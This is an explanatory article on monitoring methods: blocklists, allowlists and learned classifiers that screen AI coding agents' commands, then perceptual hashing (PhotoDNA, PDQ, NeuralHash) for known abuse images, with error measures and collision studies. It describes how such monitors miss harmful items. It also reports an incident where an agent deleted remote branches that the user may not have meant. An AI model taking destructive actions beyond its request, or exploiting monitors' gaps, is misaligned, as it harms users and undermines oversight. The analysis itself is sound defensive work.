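# Known-item matching and learned classifiers for monitoring AI outputs and actions

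## Matching against a list and judging with a trained model

A monitor is a system that checks the outputs or actions of another system and allows, blocks or reports them. Online services have run monitors on their users' uploads since at least the mid-2000s to find spam, illegal images and other content that the law or their own rules forbid. AI developers now run monitors on AI systems too, first on the text these systems write and more recently on their actions.

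Most of these monitors use one or both of two methods. Known-item matching flags an item that equals or closely resembles an entry on a prepared list. A learned classifier is a trained model that judges whether an item, even one it has never seen, belongs to a category. As Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bugs in our Pockets*, services that scan photographs use both. They find copies of known images by comparing short codes computed from the pictures (perceptual hashing), and look for new forbidden images with a model trained on forbidden and innocuous examples.

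The two methods overlap slightly. A perceptual hash can catch a picture that is not on the list if it differs only slightly from one that is, and a single pattern on a list of commands can match many related commands. The methods differ in when the judgement happens. With a list, somebody has already decided that the item is bad, and the monitor only has to recognise it, whereas a classifier judges the item when it arrives. Both take in an item and return a verdict, so the same measures of error apply to both.

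The newer monitors watch agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, includes in its definition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". The language model inside an agent doesn't run anything itself. *How tool use works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request (a tool call), other software carries it out, and the result is returned to the conversation. A monitor placed between the request and its execution can stop a harmful action before it happens.

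The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that action monitoring observes what a model does, not how it reasons. Developers also monitor models' written reasoning and internal computations, using separate techniques that have their own problems.

### One command, two checks

Suppose a developer's disk is so full that her program won't build, and she asks a coding agent to clear the temporary files out of her project. The agent finds a forty-gigabyte folder called `old_runs` and asks to run `rm -r old_runs`, which would delete the folder and everything in it.

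Before the command runs, software compares the command's text with a list of three forbidden commands. One erases the whole disk, one deletes the user's home folder, and one overwrites the team's shared copy of the code. None matches, so the first check lets the command through.

Next, a trained model receives the developer's request and the proposed command, and classifies whether she wanted the command run. She asked for temporary files to be deleted. Nothing she wrote covers `old_runs`, which could hold several months of experiment results. The model classifies the command as unwanted, so the software blocks it and sends the agent a message telling it to find another way or ask.

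If the developer had instead written "delete old_runs, I have a copy", the same command would be harmless. A list that checks only the command's text has to treat the two cases alike. She could add an entry that forbids every use of the deletion command, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses such a rule as an example. That entry would block the harmful deletion, but also the harmless one and the removal of all the temporary files she did want gone. The same documentation warns that this kind of rule matches the text of a command, so it does not catch the same program invoked in another form.

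The model can tell the two cases apart because it reads the request as well as the command. It can also misjudge either one, and its mistakes are much harder to predict than those of a three-line list that anyone can read.

The danger in the invented case is real. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) and the agent issued a delete for the ones on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode puts a classifier in front of such actions, and Anthropic's configuration guide places fixed deny rules ahead of the classifier, as in the invented case. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes another system that applies fixed rules before a model. This order makes sense because the rules take about a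 tenth of a millisecond per call, while the small language model, which its developers fine-tuned on 273 labelled examples, takes about 800 milliseconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another default. In those sessions, a trained reviewer of this kind gives most of the approvals that a person used to give.

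### Four measures of error

Both checks make mistakes, and four numbers describe them. For example, a monitor might sort 1,000 tool calls, 20 of them harmful, as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor misses, 4 of 20, or 20%. Many authors instead report recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor catches, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

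The last two are easy to confuse. This monitor flags only one harmless call in twenty, and yet three of every four alarms are false. Both statements are true because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a small fraction of a large group swamps a large fraction of a small one. Writing *b* for the base rate, FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

precision = *b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR]

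If the base rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the monitor doesn't change, its precision drops from about 25% to about 3%. Readers can therefore learn little from a published false positive rate about what share of alarms are real unless they also know the base rate.

Regulators have started to write this into their requirements. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) would have certain online services in the UK match uploads against lists of intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, asks for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" and wants services to take into account the base rate, meaning how prevalent such images are on the service. It also lists "the proportion of detected content that is a false positive". That proportion is one minus precision (75% in the table), not the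 false positive rate (5%).

The four numbers also differ in how easy they are to measure. Where human reviewers look at the flagged items, measuring precision takes almost no extra work. The false negative rate is harder to measure because it depends on harmful items that the monitor let through, which usually nobody looked at again. To estimate it, testers have to plant harmful examples or go back through a sample of what passed. The base rate is hard to estimate for the same reason.

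### Lists of bad items and lists of permitted ones

The list in the invented case was a blocklist, meaning that the system refuses whatever matches and permits the rest. With an allowlist, the system permits whatever matches and refuses the rest, or at least holds it for a closer look. Computer security has long used both, under various names. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US standards institute NIST, contrast antivirus software, which blocks known bad activity and permits everything else, with tools that permit only the programs an organisation has approved.

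A blocklist lets new harmful items through (false negatives), while an allowlist stops new harmless ones (false positives). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 IT security actions* (2022) recommends denying everything and permitting by exception, because threats change and multiply too fast for a list of bad programs to stay current. It also tells organisations to check that the allowlist doesn't block harmless code that people need for their work. Allowlists need considerable upkeep. If an allowlist identifies programs by their exact contents, every software update produces a file that is no longer on it.

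This advice suits some settings much better than others. Sedgewick and his co-authors find allowlists most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, such as a public kiosk that runs little besides a web browser. Image matching has to rely on lists of bad items, because nearly every harmless photograph people upload is new and a service that accepted only approved pictures would refuse almost all of them. Coding agents fall between these cases. Much of what they do is reading files and searching text, which changes nothing, and Claude Code has a built-in allowlist for such tools. But people use agents for work that nobody has specified in advance, and no list of approved commands will cover it.

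An allowlist also offers little protection if even one entry is too broad. A rule that permits any shell command, or any script in a general-purpose programming language, permits almost everything. Anthropic drops such rules when a user enters auto mode, because otherwise "the commands most capable of causing damage" would bypass the classifier.

Some items are on neither list. Sedgewick and colleagues use the word "graylist" for things that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious, and suggest that the system might ask the user or notify an administrator. In a coding agent, the learned classifier judges these items in place of the person who would otherwise be asked, so its importance depends on how many there are.

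### What images can teach about agents

Image matching has a longer and more public record than any system that monitors AI agents. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of the transparency data that companies publish about the sexual exploitation of minors, reports that all but two or three of the organisations it surveyed scan uploads with perceptual hashing, typically using Microsoft's PhotoDNA. They mainly look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies have made public claims about how rarely matching errs, and outside researchers have tested some of them. In August 2021 Apple proposed to check photographs on its customers' own devices, and fourteen computer scientists and security researchers, including Abelson, replied with a long technical critique. Such disputes reveal design details that companies would otherwise keep private, but not all of them. PhotoDNA,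 for example, was available only under a nondisclosure agreement when Abelson and colleagues wrote.

Matching remains in use, and Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends extending it to intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including explicit deepfakes.

The comparison with agents is weak in one important respect, because abuse images circulate as copies. A file that has been resized or re-encoded is still the same harmful picture. Clearinghouses such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK receive reports of these images, are legally allowed to keep them, and compile the lists of hashes that services use. One human judgement about an image then applies to every later copy.

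An agent's harmful action may never have occurred in that form before, because the agent composes each command for the task at hand, with the file names and settings that apply. Whether the command does harm can also depend on facts outside it, such as whether the developer had a copy of her folder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use of a system, and much of agents' work fits this description. An entry in a database of abuse images normally records something that exists, whereas an entry on a blocklist of commands is often someone's prediction of what could go wrong.

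The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some dangerous commands recur, such as those that wipe a disk, and a short list handles them well. Conversely, *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation in encrypted services, cautions that much abuse material is new and that a matching tool cannot block it.

How much a matcher can catch depends on the share of harmful items that repeat an entry on its list. If that share is *r*, even a matcher that recognises every repeat has a false negative rate of 1 − *r*. If 15 of the 20 harmful calls in the table were repeats, it would miss a quarter of them. If only 2 were, it would miss nine in ten, and no improvement in the matching technique would change that. A longer list, an allowlist or a classifier might reduce the misses.

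For images, researchers can try to estimate *r* by counting how often the same picture turns up. For agents, *r* depends on what counts as the same action. Few harmful commands will repeat an earlier one character for character, but more will use the same program in the same way. If the description is as loose as "deletes something the user wanted to keep", a great many harmful actions are repeats, but comparing text with a list will not find them because a person or a model has to judge what the user wanted.

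## How a perceptual hash recognises a known image

Services check uploads by comparing hashes, because comparing every new file with the forbidden pictures themselves would be slow and few organisations may lawfully keep CSAM. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the same file always gives the same code. Farid (2021), a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to develop PhotoDNA, writes that it should be practically impossible to reconstruct a picture from its code. Clearinghouses can then give companies a list of hashes without giving them any abuse images.

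### Why exact copies are not enough

Most hash functions in everyday computing are cryptographic. One of Farid's examples uses MD5, an old cryptographic hash function that turns any file into 32 characters. The text "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" gives a code beginning 7b2cc72c. With a lowercase "a" at the start, the code begins 6df033f2, and the rest is just as different. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains that changing a single pixel in a picture should also produce a code with no similarity to the old one.

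This sensitivity to small changes is often useful. Someone who downloads a program can compare its hash with the one the publisher announced and detect even a single altered byte. False matches are also extremely unlikely, because two different files almost never share a hash. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a paper about duplicates among three-dimensional medical images, describes this sensitivity as essential for checking that a file is intact but poorly suited to finding duplicates that have gone through harmless processing.

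A picture rarely stays the same file for long, because people resize it and apps compress it to save bandwidth. Microsoft notes that each such change produces a new hash, even if a viewer sees no difference. A list of cryptographic hashes would then miss the altered copy. Farid still thinks every service should use such a list, with perceptual hashing as a further layer to catch many of the variants.

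### From a picture to a code

A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, not on the exact bytes in its file. In a simple version that Ofcom describes, the software first standardises the photograph by removing its colour and shrinking it. This makes large and small copies nearly identical and removes most of the fine detail that compression alters.

The software then extracts features by laying a grid of five by five cells over the miniature and averaging the brightness inside each cell. The resulting 25 numbers describe roughly where the picture is light and dark. To turn them into a code, the software writes 1 for each cell that is brighter than the average of all the cells and 0 for each darker one. Brightening the whole photograph raises the cells and their average together, so most of the digits stay the same.

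Next, the software measures the distance from this code to each code on the list. The simplest measure, the Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which two codes differ. The software reports a match if the distance to any listed code is no larger than the distance threshold.

None of these steps identifies what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

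### Moving the threshold

With a grid of four by four cells, each picture gets a 16-bit code. The codes below are invented.

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the listed code |
|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 0110 1111 0110 0010 | 0 |
| Copy with a white logo in one corner | 0110 1101 0110 0011 | 2 |
| Unrelated harmless picture | 0100 1011 1110 1011 | 5 |

The logo brightened the bottom right cell, so the last digit went from 0 to 1. It also raised the average slightly, so a cell in the second row that had only just counted as bright now counts as dark. The harmless picture shows something unrelated, but its light and dark areas happen to be in similar places.

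A threshold of 0 misses the copy. Any threshold from 2 to 4 catches it without matching the harmless picture. At 5, the harmless picture matches too, which is a collision. A more heavily edited copy might differ from the listed code in six bits. Any threshold high enough to catch that copy would also flag the harmless picture, so whoever runs the system would have to decide which mistake to accept.

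False matches also grow quickly as the threshold rises. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit codes, one equals the listed code, 137 lie within two bits of it, and 6,885 lie within five. If the codes of unrelated pictures were spread evenly over all the possibilities, a harmless picture would match a given entry about once in 480 times at a threshold of 2, and about once in ten at a threshold of 5. Each entry added to the list raises the chance of a false match. With a thousand random entries and a threshold of 2, nearly nine in ten harmless pictures would match at least one.

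Real systems therefore use much longer codes. The extra length helps less than expected from the arithmetic, because many photographs share a layout, such as a bright sky at the top or a single object in the middle. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training image generators, reports removing about 21.6 million duplicates with pHash, an open-source function that produces 64-bit codes. At thresholds of 2 and 4, pHash found copies that differed only in compression, resolution or slight colour changes, but it also confused pictures with similar layouts, such as different objects centred on a white background.

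A matching threshold that suits one use may be wrong for another. Removing a few extra pictures does little harm when someone is thinning out a dataset, but a service that reports its users to the police has to be much more careful about false matches. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, knows of no official threshold for PhotoDNA and leaves the choice to PhotoDNA's users. In his tests, raising the threshold caught more altered copies but eventually also matched different pictures.

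### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Three well-known functions follow the same broad steps but extract very different features.

| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and year | Microsoft with Farid, 2009 | Facebook (now Meta), 2019 | Apple, 2021 |
| Features | Changes in brightness within small squares | Broad patterns of light and dark | Output of a neural network |
| Length of code | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 96 bits |
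| What counts as a match | A small enough distance | A small enough distance | The same code |
| Algorithm | Unpublished | Open source | Partly described by Apple |

Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) describes PhotoDNA only in outline. The software converts the picture to black and white, divides it into squares and quantifies the shading, without facial recognition. Microsoft has never disclosed the exact algorithm, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel explain in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that researchers can compute PhotoDNA hashes with leaked code, although the code does not show the mathematical steps.

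Steinebach reconstructed a likely version of the algorithm from the available information. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels and covers it with 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide. Within each square, it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, and records four totals. The resulting hash has 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Because these are numbers rather than single bits, software usually compares two hashes by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, here in 144 dimensions.

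Anyone can inspect the PDQ software. Its developers wrote it from scratch but drew much of their inspiration from pHash, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes the steps. The software reduces the picture to a greyscale square of 64 by 64 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. It keeps a 16 by 16 block of the resulting values and discards the rest, which represent patterns that matter little to human perception. Each of the 256 remaining values becomes a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 otherwise, so about half the digits in any PDQ hash are ones.

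Apple's NeuralHash uses features learned by a neural network rather than chosen by hand. According to Twenning and colleagues, the software resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, in colour, and passes it to the network, which outputs a list of numbers. Apple trained the network to produce similar numbers for pictures that look alike. A final step compresses these numbers into 96 bits in a way that tends to give similar pictures similar codes. Apple wanted altered copies to get exactly the same code because its privacy-preserving comparison method detects equal codes. The distance threshold is in effect zero, so any tolerance for resizing or recompression has to come from the network and the final step.

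### A learned model that only matches

NeuralHash is a trained model, but it performs known-item matching. Twenning and colleagues stress that Apple trained it to compare pictures, not to detect CSAM. It would flag nothing if its list of known images were empty. Given a list of cat photographs, it would flag copies of those photographs but not other pictures of cats.

A monitor is therefore a matcher if it only decides whether a picture is on the list, whatever technique it uses. A learned matcher, though, loses some of the predictability that makes lists attractive. Anyone can work out by hand which pictures the five-by-five grid will confuse, but nobody can do this for a neural network by reading its weights.

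Later researchers have used general-purpose models in the same role. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses DINOv2, a network that converts an image into 768 numbers that change little when the image is cropped or blurred. The method condenses these numbers to 96 bits, counts how many match a stored code, and compares that count with a threshold. Here too, the code is derived from a model's output, but the result still depends on what is in the database.

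### How a picture gets onto the list

In an interview with Fairbrother (2021) in *Safeguarding Podcast*, Farid recalls that before PhotoDNA, technology companies had spent years trying to work out how software could tell whether a picture shows a child, how old the child is, and whether the content is sexually explicit. They said it was too hard, and Farid thinks they were right at the time. Then Ernie Allen, who led NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, told a meeting that its staff had already confirmed millions of abuse images by hand and that the same ones kept circulating for years. Farid suggested looking only for those images, which led to PhotoDNA.

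People still had to judge which images to include, and they were conservative with the first database. Farid told Fairbrother that it contained only images of children under 12, that every image showed an explicit sexual act, and that human moderators had vetted each one three times. Limiting the list to young children avoided disputes about age. In *Professor Hany Farid, University of California, Berkeley*, a contribution to the annual report of the IWF, the British clearinghouse, Farid wrote that by 2021 the IWF had more than one million image hashes to share with companies and police.

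If an altered copy escapes the matcher and a reviewer later recognises it, its hash can be added to the list. Farid expects this to catch most variants over time.

A perceptual hash doesn't show whether a picture is abusive, so matching misses any abusive picture that no reviewer has seen. Adding entries to the list of known images takes human time, and Farid conceded to Fairbrother that people produce abusive material faster than reviewers can vet it.

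The slides for *Rethinking the detection of child sexual abuse imagery on the internet*, which use data up to about 2018, show that 84% of reported images had been reported only once. They conclude that this long tail makes traditional hash lists ineffective. That seems too strong, because the figure counts distinct images, not how often each one appears. If 84 of 100 images appear once and the other 16 appear 50 times each, there are 884 appearances, of which 784 (89%) are repeats. A complete, promptly updated list could catch all of those repeats, but it would miss the first appearance of every image. The 84% figure is therefore compatible with a high or a low value of *r*, the share of harmful items that repeat an entry on the list.

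Farid also argues that a single match can expose images that are not on any list. He told Fairbrother that people who trade in this material usually hold hundreds or thousands of images. If one image is on the list, the police can obtain a warrant for the rest, and reviewers can add any new images to the list. This works only if the person has at least one listed image and somebody investigates.

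### The requirements of 2008

In the interview, Fairbrother lists the companies' original requirements, which Farid agrees were "set up to fail". The software had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly classify no more than one image in 50 billion as CSAM, classify at least 99% correctly, and avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable content. By Fairbrother's account, these requirements were for recognising abuse images in general, before Farid narrowed the task. A matcher that met them would make at most one false match in 50 billion images and recognise at least 99% of listed images.

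Matching software needs a very low rate of false matches because platforms receive so many uploads. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019) put uploads to Facebook at about one billion a day. At that volume, software that wrongly flagged one upload in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false matches a day, while a rate of one in 50 billion would produce one every 50 days.

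This assumes that the rate applies to each uploaded picture, which is how Fairbrother words it. If it applied to each comparison between two pictures, false matches would be far more common, because a service with a million hashes on its list makes up to a million comparisons for every upload. One error in 50 billion comparisons would then become roughly one false match in 50,000 uploads, or 20,000 false matches a day on a billion daily uploads. Anyone quoting an error rate for a matcher should say whether it is per upload or per comparison and, if it is per comparison, how long the list is.

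Farid's early claims for PhotoDNA were more modest than the requirements. The Washington Times (2010) quoted him as saying that it detected about 98% of images, with a false positive rate below one in a billion. In his 2019 testimony, he gave an "expected error rate" of about one in 50 billion, the same as the requirement. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that he did not explain how he arrived at it.

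## How often image matching is wrong

The European Commission has adopted Farid's unexplained figure of one error in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. Its *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), a report on the EU law that lets messaging services scan for CSAM, gives PhotoDNA's false positive rate as "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". The only source it cites for this, in a footnote, is Farid's 2019 testimony, which doesn't mention any testing. The Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives the same figure with the same source, and repeats it in its conclusions.

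Farid gives the figure in one sentence of his testimony, where he contrasts PhotoDNA with a Facebook model that distinguished pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with 91% accuracy. He did not say what pictures, distance threshold or length of list he had in mind. Fairbrother attributed a 2008 requirement with the same figure to the technology companies, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set it jointly. In either case, the figure seems to have started as a design target and been presented as a test result by the time it reached the Commission.

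Other organisations give very different figures. ICMEC, an international child protection organisation, puts the false positive rate at one in 10 billion. Steinebach cites NCMEC's claim of less than one in a trillion, with under 2% of copies missed, but suspects that the claim mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions. Farid's 2010 figure was one in a billion, so the published rates for the same software differ by a factor of about a thousand.

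### A test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven tested PhotoDNA and NeuralHash in a paper published at USENIX Security in 2026. They hashed 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces from CelebA, a public research collection. They then checked each photograph for matches against all the others, as if the others were entries on a list of known images.

The researchers counted a false match when the software matched two photographs that looked different. They decided doubtful cases in the software's favour. They also identified at least 4,629 images that duplicated or closely resembled another in the collection, and worked out how many of these the software failed to match.

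| | False matches | Photographs involved | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 2 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 64 | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 12 | 24 | 64.7% |

The researchers took the two PhotoDNA thresholds from earlier work. At the higher threshold, PhotoDNA found 294 more copies and produced 31 more false matches than at the lower one.

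NeuralHash performed badly on both measures. It produced its first collision after about 70,000 pictures of celebrity faces, whereas a perfectly random 96-bit code would, on average, produce its first after about 280 trillion pictures.

The researchers looked for the cause in the individual digits. In an ideal code, each digit is 1 for half of all pictures, and no digit helps predict another. NeuralHash came close to this for photographs without people. For faces, 30 of the 96 digits were clearly more likely to be one value than the other. About 14% of digit pairs also agreed noticeably more or less often than chance would produce, compared with 0.2% for the photographs without people. If the uneven digits were the only problem, the first collision would still be expected at about 12 trillion pictures, so most of the loss must come from digits that vary together. This makes sense, because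 portraits taken from the front have similar layouts.

Blurring the photographs made false matches far more common, with 126 after medium blurring and 270 after heavy blurring. Neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced any false matches among the same number of photographs without people.

The researchers notified both companies, and Apple replied that it had reproduced all the results and was investigating solutions. The researchers also confirm that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Apple has dropped its plan to scan photographs, but NeuralHash remains on its devices. A newer version of NeuralHash, from around the end of 2023, also gave 12 false matches on the unblurred faces.

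### What a code's bits are worth

To estimate what would happen with longer lists, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated how long a perfectly random code would have to be to collide as often as the real one. This effective length, *n′*, is the number of independent bits that the code is worth. A harmless picture then has a chance of 2^(−*n′*) of matching any one entry, and its chance of matching at least one of *M* entries is:

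1 − (1 − 2^(−*n′*))^*M*

NeuralHash gave 24 of about 200,000 photographs of unblurred faces (0.012%) the same code as a picture that looked different. Each photograph could collide with about 200,000 others, so the chance of a false match per comparison was roughly one in 1.7 billion, or 2^(−30.7). On faces, NeuralHash's 96-bit code therefore produces false matches about as often as a random 31-bit code would. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code is equivalent to 34.2 random bits at a threshold of 150 and only 29.2 at 175.

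Putting these lengths into the formula gives the estimated share of harmless face photographs that would match something on the list.

| Entries on the list | PhotoDNA at 150 | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA at 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.005% | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 0.55% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 0.51% | 5.5% | 16.1% |

As long as the chance of a false match is small, it grows in proportion to the length of the list, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches. One more bit of effective hash length would halve the number of false matches.

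A test with a short list is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will behave once the list has grown. Farid told Fairbrother that the database had 12 signatures when his team was testing PhotoDNA and later grew to 80,000. At an effective length of 34.2 bits, about one harmless face in 1.6 billion would match a list of 12. With 80,000 entries, about one in 250,000 would match, and with a million, a size the IWF's list had passed by 2021, about one in 20,000.

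The study labels its estimates by the number of images hashed, which readers can easily mistake for the number of uploads. A service that checks 100 million uploads against a million entries has the error rates in the table's top row, not its bottom row. The number of uploads determines how many false matches those rates produce. With PhotoDNA at 150, 100 million harmless faces would produce about 5,000 false matches.

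### Whether the claim fails

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions' false match rates exceed the limit of one in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. If the limit applies to each picture, they are clearly right. With a million entries on the list, one face in 20,000 produces a false match, which is 2.5 million times the limit.

The result is very different if the limit applies to each comparison between two pictures. The collection contains about 20 billion pairs, and PhotoDNA at 150 falsely matched one of them. One false match is too few to tell whether the true rate is one in 20 billion or one in 50 billion. At 175, the rate was about one in 600 million pairs, roughly 80 times the limit.

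Farid may have meant his figure to apply to each comparison between two images, not to each upload. He told Fairbrother that PhotoDNA's signatures are "distinct on the order of one to approximately 50 billion", which sounds more like a statement about pairs. If so, his figure could be roughly right at a strict threshold. The Commission's phrase "rate of false positives" would still be misleading, because most readers will take it as the chance that a service flags an innocent picture.

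The study's error rates may not match those of a real service. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white. The researchers asked organisations that hold real CSAM for access but did not get it, and they accept that error rates on such material may be somewhat lower. Their formula also assumes that uploads and list entries are the same kind of picture, whereas a real service compares holiday photos, screenshots and memes with abuse images.

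The estimates for long lists extrapolate far beyond the data, and for PhotoDNA at 150 they are based on one collision. The method predicted the number of false matches well wherever there were enough to check, including for PhotoDNA at 175. This supports the arithmetic, but not the assumption that other pictures behave like celebrity portraits.

The study's conclusion also overstates the error rates in its tables. It gives false positive rates from 0.1% to more than 10%, but the rates measured on unblurred faces were 0.001% to 0.03%. It describes false negative rates as consistently above 20%, but PhotoDNA's rate at 175 was 17.8%.

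### The first NeuralHash collisions

NeuralHash had already caused an argument about collisions in August 2021, soon after Apple announced its plan. A programmer extracted the function from Apple's software, and another used it to construct two different-looking pictures with the same code. Some coverage treated this as a serious flaw, but Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, answered "Not much" to the title question of Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*

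People can deliberately alter pictures to match a listed code or to stop matching one. Rescorla considered this an obvious consequence of how perceptual hashes work and thought any assessment of Apple's plan should already have accounted for it. Apple's defenses against innocent pictures altered to match were a secret list, a second perceptual hash run on its own servers, and human reviewers.

He thought the second hash would help only if it rarely confused the same pictures as NeuralHash, and he wanted Apple to publish figures on this overlap. He also thought human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police, but would work poorly if reviewers received too many pictures.

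A constructed collision proves that two different pictures can share a code, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with unaltered photographs. To find out, Brad Dwyer ran NeuralHash on the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train image classifiers (Roboflow, *neuralhash collisions*, 2021). Excluding identical files, he found 595 matches, and on inspection nearly all were resized, recompressed or watermarked copies. Two were false matches, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm, all photographed against plain backgrounds.

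Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their study as the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer's two came about five years earlier. Their new finding is how much more common such collisions are among faces. Dwyer's collection contains about a trillion distinct pairs of images, so his collision rate is roughly one in 500 billion. A pair of celebrity portraits was about 300 times as likely to collide. NeuralHash therefore has an effective length of about 39 bits on ImageNet and 31 on faces.

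Dwyer concluded that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected. He thought his result was plausibly in line with Apple's own test, in which 100 million photographs produced three false matches against a list of known abuse images. He could not check this properly because he didn't know how long the list was.

Rescorla was right about the constructed pair, since both Apple's critics and its defenders could have predicted it. The later findings on faces matter more for ordinary users because they involve no attacker. They also mean that NeuralHash has no single false match rate, even with a fixed list, because the rate depends on what the photographs show.

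### Two tests of PhotoDNA

Steinebach viewed PhotoDNA much more favourably than the Leuven researchers did. He recommended a threshold between 150 and 175 as a good compromise because he saw no false matches in that range and, for many common operations, found about 99% of the altered copies. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say their results contradict his.

The two studies' results on false matches are compatible. Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another, about two million pairs, and 600 pictures with the rest of a general collection of 160,000, about 96 million more. If PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175 falsely matches one pair in 600 million, as it did with the celebrity faces, he had only about a one in six chance of seeing any false match. The Leuven test covered about 200 times as many pairs. Steinebach had warned that his experiments were minimal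 compared with practical use, and that services checking billions of images against larger databases might need a lower threshold.

The gap in missed copies, about 1% against 18% to 24%, is too wide to be chance. It probably has more to do with what each study counted as a copy. Steinebach made his copies by recompressing and resizing photographs, so he knew that each pair came from the same original. PhotoDNA recognised nearly 99% of these copies at a threshold of 150 and more than 99% at 175. It did considerably worse with some other edits.

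Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead searched an existing collection for pictures that a person would see as the same or nearly so, such as identical images, the same image with a different filter, or two images with very similar poses. Images with similar poses may be separate shots of the same person, so a matcher that fails to link them has not necessarily missed a copy. Their 24.1% combines every kind of resemblance, so it is a poor estimate of how many recompressed abuse images PhotoDNA would miss. Steinebach's 1% is too optimistic because people who share abuse images don't limit themselves to the edits that PhotoDNA handles best.

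### What the companies' own figures count

Services that scan real messages could provide better evidence than either test. Meta's figures are the best known. According to the European Commission, Meta acted on 1.5 million items in messages involving EU users in 2024. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of those it had acted on. In 2023, it restored 11,600 of 3.6 million items, or 0.32%.

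Meta's 0.12% is a share of flagged items, not of harmless ones, so it is closer to one minus precision than to a false positive rate. Calculating a false positive rate would require the number of harmless items Meta checked, which Meta did not report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel nevertheless call the 0.12% a false positive rate and say it is in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA. The European Commission had already warned in 2023 that companies' reversal rates do not necessarily reflect what statisticians mean by false positives.

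Even as a measure of wrong flags, 0.12% is probably too low, because it includes only mistakes that somebody appealed. Users appealed only about 5% of the decisions, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded. If people with innocent pictures are at least as likely to appeal as everyone else, and Meta judged the appeals correctly, the true share of wrong flags is between 0.12% and 2.3%. Meta's figure also combines all its detection methods, so it can't be attributed to PhotoDNA or any other single tool.

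Google's figures are more useful because they cover only its hash matching and count every flagged item that human reviewers did not confirm, whether or not anyone appealed. In 2024, reviewers did not confirm 10 of 1,834 flagged items (0.54%), down from 18 of 1,576 the year before. These numbers suggest that a match is usually right. But Google did not report how many items it scanned, so the share of all scanned items that were wrongly flagged cannot be calculated.

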